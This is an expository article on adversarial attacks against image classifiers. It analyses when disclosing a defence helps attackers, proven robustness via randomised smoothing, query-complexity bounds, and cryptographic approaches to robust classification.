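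Attackers generally did better when the substitute matched the target. With the VNI-FGSM attack, for example, defended CIFAR-10 models misclassified 15.68% of pictures made using ordinary substitutes and 29.47% of those made using a defended one. For ordinary models, the rates were 85.55% and 29.82%. Two of the weaker attacks, BIA and SSAH, did not follow this pattern on ImageNet. The robustness of a defended substitute made little difference, so the team used the one with median robustness in their games.

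The table gives results for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 brightness steps. Each number is the attacker's payoff, which is the percentage of pictures that the target got wrong.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended substitute | 34.84 | 36.41 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both sides use undefended models, the service should switch to a defended one, which reduces its error rate to 30.01%. The attacker should then switch to a defended substitute, which raises the error rate to 36.41%. The service can now reduce it to 34.84% by going back to an undefended model, and the attacker should then go back to an undefended substitute, which returns both sides to their starting choices.

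Let q be the probability that the service uses an undefended model. The attacker's average payoff is

with an undefended substitute: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

with a defended substitute: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q.

The service's best q makes the attacker's two payoffs equal. This gives 29.72q = 6.40, so q = 21.53%, and the attacker's payoff is 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.2153 = 36.07. By the same method, the attacker should use an undefended substitute 5.28% of the time.

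Suppose the service must instead announce one fixed choice. The attacker gets 58.16 by matching its attack to an undefended model, but only 36.41 if the service announces a defended one. The service therefore chooses the defended model and does 0.34 points worse than in the mixed equilibrium.

Fenaux's team repeated this for all nine attacks on both collections. In 11 of the 18 cases, announcing a fixed choice left the service worse off by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. They conclude that transparency about a defence can harm security.

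### Is the loss larger than the measurement error?

The count of 11 out of 18 is weaker evidence than it appears, because measurement errors can create an apparent loss where none exists but never an apparent gain to offset it. A service that can randomise can always do at least as well as one that has to make a single announced choice, so the loss can never be negative.

In the ImageNet example, the loss is 21.53% of the 1.57-point difference between the two numbers in the bottom row, so it depends on whether that difference is real. The paper gives no margins of error. With 5,000 photographs, the standard error of one model's error rate would be about 0.7 points. The choice of models probably adds more uncertainty, because one number is an average over 68 undefended models and the other over 17 defended ones. The difference would be at least twice its standard error only if error rates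 within each group had a standard deviation of at most about 3 points. That seems unlikely for models from many research teams, although the paper doesn't report the spread.

The loss also depends on the choice of substitute. In this example, it is 0.34 points with the median defended substitute, 0.41 with the most robust and 0.53 with the least robust. In the same game on CIFAR-10, there is no loss with the median or most robust substitute, and a loss of about 0.03 with the least robust.

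The best evidence for a real loss comes from AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where the loss is 1.04 points. The corresponding difference there is 8.5 points instead of 1.57. But an attacker facing a defended CIFAR-10 model would prefer VNI-FGSM, which causes errors 29.47% of the time, against 25.05% for AutoAttack. When Fenaux's team let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, the loss was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

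There is also a problem with the payoffs, which credit the attacker with pictures that the model would have got wrong anyway. On ImageNet, these make up 24.22% for undefended models and 28.34% for defended ones. Subtracting them leaves only the errors that the attack adds:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Defended substitute | 10.62 | 8.07 |

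The defended model is now better against both substitutes. The service should always use it, the attacker should always use the matching substitute, and the service loses nothing by disclosing its defence. So in the original game, the service used an undefended model 21.53% of the time only because that model makes fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures. With the same correction, disclosure hurts the service in only four of the 18 cases. If the attacker can choose among the nine attacks, disclosure causes no loss on either collection.

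Ordinary mistakes matter to a service, so the original payoffs are a defensible measure of its total errors, but they are less suitable as a measure of security. The experiments show convincingly that attackers benefit from matching the target, but they give only weak evidence that announcing a defence causes a meaningful loss.

### Disclosing the probabilities or the draw

Even the 0.34 points are not a cost of disclosure in general, because the team's transparent service isn't allowed to randomise. Suppose it instead announces that it will use an undefended model 21.53% of the time, and keeps each draw secret. The attacker gets 36.07 with either substitute, exactly as before. This follows from the minimax theorem, which Meunier's team extended to a much larger game. The service loses only if the attacker learns which model it will actually use:

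| What the service does and discloses | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|
| Mixes and discloses nothing | 36.07 |
| Mixes and discloses the probabilities | 36.07 |
| Always uses a defended model and says so | 36.41 |
| Mixes and discloses each draw beforehand | 41.09 |

The last figure is 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41. A service that can't keep its draws secret should therefore always use the defended model instead of randomising.

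This fits Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Here the probabilities are part of the design, and the draw is the key. It is a very weak key, because it has only two possible values, whereas a cryptographic key has far too many to guess. An attacker who always guesses that the model is defended is right 78% of the time.

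Fenaux and colleagues accept that security should not rest on secrecy alone but argue that secrecy often helps. Their results show that it would help most if attackers didn't suspect a defence and so used only undefended substitutes, as earlier benchmarks assumed. The best attack would then cause 12.58 points fewer errors on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 fewer on ImageNet. But a service can't rely on this much larger benefit, because an attacker can switch to a defended substitute without learning anything from the service.

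An attacker with query access can also test for a defence. Suppose the service uses one model for all queries, and the attacker submits 50 pictures altered with VNI-FGSM on an undefended substitute. At the average ImageNet rates, an undefended model would get about 29 wrong and a defended one about 15. Individual models vary, but a difference this large would often show which kind the service uses. Choosing the model anew for each query would prevent this test from working, but it would expose the undefended model to query attacks, which are not part of the game. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled an undefended ImageNet network about twice as often as an adversarially trained one.

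Secrecy also keeps out people who might find a flaw and report it. Dbouk and Shanbhag could show that Pinot's mixture was weaker than it looked because Pinot's team had published how it worked. A service that kept the same defence secret might have continued to trust the 55% figure.

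## What can an attacker with only query access provably not do?

Unlike the tests that Pinot's mixture passed, a mathematical proof can rule out attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions hold. Three different limits could stop an attacker:

- No adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. The toy classifier labels the dog picture correctly after every change of up to 2.5 per pixel, so an attacker with an ε of 2 has nothing to find.
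- An adversarial example exists, but finding it takes too many queries. With an ε of 4 and whole brightness steps, the four-pixel picture has 9⁴ = 6,561 versions. If a classifier got only one of them wrong, at a random place, the search would take about 3,280 queries on average.
- An adversarial example exists, but finding it takes too much computation. The attacker might have to forge a digital signature, for instance.

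### Proving that there is nothing to find

Randomised smoothing can prove that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of a picture. The service adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Qin's noise defence classifies only one noisy copy, so its answers vary at random. A vote over many copies varies much less, which makes a proof possible.

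Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, consider a model that gives the noisy copies label A with probability p_A and the runner-up label with probability p_B. They prove that A still wins the vote after any change with an L2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

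The proof considers the worst-case model, the one for which a change to the picture would most reduce label A's share of the votes. Changing the picture shifts all its noisy copies, and the worst-case model has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to that shift. In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces label A's share from 90% to 75%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%. Since a real model could have such a boundary, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

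This theorem holds for any model, including the networks now in commercial use, if the service smooths it. It also holds against white-box attackers, and therefore against anyone with only query access. But it does not cover changes larger than R. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 size of 0.64 is equivalent to changing every value by 0.42 of a brightness step. Many tests of query attacks use an L∞ budget of 0.05, which allows an L2 size of up to 19.4, about 30 times as large. Cropping and blurring usually exceed the radius too.

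The table shows results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed model labels correctly with a proven radius at least as large as the one stated.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes ordinary pictures harder to recognise. These results illustrate this trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but they date from 2019 and don't show what the best methods now achieve.

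The proofs were also slow to compute. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph to establish its radius, which took 110 seconds. The radius still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, because they estimated the probabilities from samples. A service that only needs to classify a picture, without proving a radius, can use 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds, but it has to refuse to answer when the vote is too close. Refusals occurred for 12% of ordinary pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause refusals, even within the proven radius, by moving a picture to where the vote is almost tied.

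### How few queries are enough

When adversarial examples exist, theory can show how many queries are enough to find one. Lowd and Meek posed this problem in 2005 for an attacker who wants a change almost as small as the smallest one that works. They showed that the attacker can reconstruct a linear classifier's decision boundary with a polynomial number of queries, which grows like a fixed power of the number of features rather than doubling with each additional feature.

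In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended the result to classifiers with at least one convex class. A class is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. These classifiers include linear ones and detectors that treat everything inside a sphere as normal.

The toy classifier's "dog" class is convex, which lets an attacker rule out many changes at once. Suppose the attacker measures a change by its L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, and knows that the smallest successful change has a size between 1 and 64. The attacker first tests a size of 8, the geometric mean of those limits, by sending eight pictures that each have one pixel raised or lowered by 8. The classifier labels all eight "dog". Every change of size 8 or less is a weighted average of these eight changes, so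 convexity guarantees that none of them succeeds.

The attacker now knows that the minimum cost is between 8 and 64 (it is actually 10), and repeats the test with a new cost in that range. After six rounds and at most 48 queries, the attacker has found a successful change that costs 10.4 and proved that no change costing less than 9.7 works.

This simple method takes up to two queries per feature in each round, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture. Nelson and colleagues give versions that need fewer queries, including one that needs fewer against linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek's reconstruction. They also point out that reconstructing a convex class can take exponentially many queries in the number of features, whereas evading it does not, since the attacker needs to find only one good point rather than the whole boundary.

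The theorem assumes a fixed, deterministic classifier and an attacker who can send any input. It covers simple spam filters and anomaly detectors but not deep networks, whose classes are generally not convex. For deep networks, the evidence that few queries are enough comes from experiments, such as those with DPAttack.

### How many queries are necessary

A proof that an attacker needs many queries cannot be about a single known model, because some attack would happen to contain the right changes for that model without making any queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) therefore assumes that the attacker does not know which training examples the service used. The attacker does know the training method, the true labels and the data distribution, and has unlimited computing power.

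They define query complexity as the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker fool the model on at least half as many inputs as a white-box attacker could, with at least 99% probability. The attacker must make all the queries before altering any new inputs, much like someone who trains a substitute model. The definition therefore doesn't measure how many queries it takes to attack one particular picture.

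Their main theorem uses a counting argument. There are at most 2^q possible sequences of q yes-or-no answers, so after q queries the attacker can choose among at most 2^q plans for altering inputs. Suppose no single plan works against more than one in a million of the models that training might have produced. To succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs at least 990,000 plans, and therefore at least 20 queries. If each answer were one of 1,000 labels, the same argument would show only that the attacker needs at least two queries.

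Głuch and Urbanke apply the theorem to two training methods:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their task, the two classes lie on parallel lines, and the attacker can move each input by a tenth of the gap. The boundary at any spot depends only on nearby training examples, so a query there reveals almost nothing about distant spots. The number of queries must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of training examples. However, this is proved only for attackers who want to come within some unspecified fraction of the white-box result, which may be stricter than half.
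- A quadratic neural network separates points on two concentric spheres in d dimensions. Here they argue that the number of queries grows at least in proportion to d. They prove this only for a simplified model in which the errors form a single cap on a sphere, and conjecture that the real network is no easier to attack.

The difficulty of a query-only attack can depend more on the training method than on the task. If the service instead separates the two parallel lines with a straight boundary, the attacker can locate that boundary with two binary searches, regardless of the number of training examples.

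Another of their theorems links security to accuracy. Let δ be the error rate on unaltered inputs and η the share of inputs that a white-box attacker can fool. If training is about equally likely to produce a mistake at any point near the data, the attacker needs at least

log₂(η ÷ 3δ)

queries. Earlier experiments on the concentric spheres produced a network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and adversarial examples for about half of all inputs. Even for that network, the formula guarantees only 64 queries. For a classifier with a 5% error rate that a white-box attacker can always fool, it guarantees three.

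They also describe a defence that works with any classifier by randomising its decision boundary, though this can double the number of errors. Ignoring constant factors, the defence forces an attacker to make k queries only if the allowed change to an input is smaller than the gap between the classes divided by k√d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For 100 queries and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, that limit is about 1/39,000 of the gap.

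None of these lower bounds gives a useful guarantee for a deployed image network. The strongest bounds cover constructed tasks, and the general formulas guarantee only that an attacker needs a very small number of queries at realistic error rates. The bounds don't protect a service that runs a publicly available model, since the attacker can download the model.

### Hard problems for the service

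Some proofs about computation limit the service rather than the attacker. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. People recognise slightly altered photographs, which counts against the first reason. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption about the data, relatively few examples are enough to find a robust classifier if one exists, though the method may take exponential time.

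To show that the third reason is possible, they constructed a two-class task in which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and there is enough data to determine a robust one. But any learner that relies on averages over the data, as most common training methods do, needs exponentially many averages to find the robust classifier.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) derives a stronger result from a standard assumption in cryptography. The task is to distinguish truly random strings from strings produced by a generator built on a product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can do this, and a classifier exists that does it even after large alterations to the strings. A learner who sees only examples can do hardly better than guess. Adding one feature that reveals the label makes ordinary classification easy, but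 an attacker can change that feature with a tiny alteration.

Both tasks are artificial. They show that robust training could be intractable even when a robust classifier exists, but not that it is intractable for photographs.

### Hard problems for the attacker

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues asked whether computationally hard problems could protect the service instead. They define security as a game, as cryptographers do. The service trains a classifier, and the attacker receives a correctly labelled input and can query the classifier. The attacker wins by changing at most b positions in the input so that the classifier returns a wrong label and doesn't report tampering.

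Their construction turns any vulnerable classifier into one that is safe in this game:

1. Each input comes with a digital signature, a short code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
2. The input also contains a public key for checking the signature. An error-correcting code spreads this key over many positions, so replacing it would exceed the attacker's budget.
3. The new classifier checks the signature. If the check fails, it reports tampering. Otherwise, it returns the old classifier's label.

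An attacker who alters the content has to forge a new signature, which is computationally infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature until one worked, so adversarial examples exist, but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find them. Garg and colleagues also built a task where this is true even though the classifier must always return a label.

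The proof applies to constructed tasks. Ordinary photographs do not come with signatures, and the paper leaves open whether anything similar is possible for image classification. The proof also depends heavily on the perturbation budget. An attacker could create a new pair of keys and sign an altered picture with them, and the classifier would accept it. The game rules this out because the new key changes more positions than the budget allows, but a real service never sees the original picture, so it could not count the changes.

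### A security challenge for a service that can refuse

*A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) uses a similar game for ordinary image classifiers. The attacker knows the training data and the method but not the random choices the service made during training. After one round of queries, the attacker has to alter a given picture so that the service returns a wrong label. A refusal by the service does not count as a success.

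The service trains many two-way classifiers, each on a different random split of the classes. One classifier might separate dogs, ships and frogs from everything else. With 200 classifiers, each class has a list of 200 plus and minus signs that records its side in every split. The service compares the classifiers' answers for an input with these lists and returns the class whose list matches best. If 20 or more answers differ from that list, it rejects the input.

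The lists for "dog" and "cat" differ in about 100 places. To make the service label a dog as a cat, the attacker has to switch more than 60 answers without knowing the splits. If the attacker switches fewer, the service still answers "dog" or refuses to answer.

The team do not prove directly that this is difficult. As is common in cryptography, they prove that the whole service is secure if a simpler system is. They assume that a change made without any queries has a chance δ of failing against a single random classifier that puts the two classes on opposite sides. They then derive

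chance of a successful attack ≤ e^(−2M(δ/2 − r)²),

where M is the number of classifiers and r the share of mismatches the service tolerates. With M = 200, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, the limit is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%. If δ is only 0.2, the formula guarantees nothing.

The proof needs two corrections. It adds up the attacker's chances over all the wrong classes but later leaves out the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit on the attacker's chance of success in the example should be about 16% if any wrong label counts as a success.

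The other problem is in the argument about what the queries reveal. The team conclude that a single classifier almost never decides whether the service answers or refuses, so the attacker learns nothing about the service's split. They treat the classifiers' answers as unrelated to the lists of signs, which is wrong for a query that resembles a real picture. If each of the 200 classifiers has a 10% chance of getting a picture wrong, a given classifier decides the outcome about 9% of the time. The published proof therefore does not fully prove security even against one round of queries.

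Shi and colleagues tested their assumption with 40 random classifiers on CIFAR-10, using transfer attacks with changes of up to 8 brightness steps. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but many pictures that the attacker altered towards "frog" changed the output of nearly every classifier. They suspect that the networks learn to detect frogs separately, whichever group the frogs are in.

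The construction applies to the kinds of networks that services use, which makes it more practical than the signature scheme. But the theorem covers only queries that the attacker chooses before seeing any answers. The team left out adaptive attacks, which use earlier answers to choose later queries, because at the time they needed at least 10,000 queries. DPAttack is adaptive and typically needs about 20 queries on commercial services, so the theorem does not cover the attack that services now have most reason to fear.

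### A defence, a watermark or a transferable attack

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every two-class task that a computer can learn with limited resources admits at least one of three things. With e as the error rate that an ordinary model can achieve, they are roughly:

- A defence. The defender trains a model and gives it to the attacker, who replies with a batch of inputs. The defender either notices the attack or gets at most a share 7e of the batch wrong, and rarely raises an alarm over ordinary data.
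- A watermark. The owner of a model can produce ordinary-looking inputs that anyone who has taken the model will get wrong. Someone who trained a model independently, with enough resources, can get them right. The owner can use these inputs to recognise stolen copies.
- A transferable attack. The attacker can produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender with comparable resources, without seeing the defender's model.

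The proof sets up a zero-sum game in which each player chooses a program of limited size. There are finitely many such programs, so the game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. If the defender's payoff at the equilibrium is high enough, the defender's strategy can be turned into a defence. Otherwise there is a watermark or a transferable attack.

The theorem also suggests that, whenever this kind of defence exists, about T² steps of computation are enough to defend against an attacker limited to T steps. For example, about a trillion steps would be enough against an attacker limited to a million.

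To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues constructed a task with encrypted data. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two classes. Half of the inputs arrive encrypted in a form that allows calculations without decryption. An attacker who learns the line with an error rate of 1% can pick points very close to it and encrypt them half of the time. A defender with more resources might have an error rate of 0.1%, but cannot see that the encrypted points are all close to the line. The defender then gets about 5% of the attacker's inputs wrong.

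The team also prove that any task with a transferable attack must contain a hard problem of the kind used in cryptography. But a defence always exists, even against attackers with unlimited computing power, if the true labels follow a rule from a sufficiently simple family, one with a small VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that rules from the family can label in every possible way.

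Unlike the constructed examples, the main theorem can apply to real two-class tasks, but it does not identify which of the three a given task admits. Using the proof to find out would require solving a game with an exponential number of programs. The theorem also requires the attacker's inputs to look like ordinary data to the defender, but it does not limit how far they may be from an original picture. Square Attack's conspicuous pictures would not look like ordinary data to a defender with a good detector.
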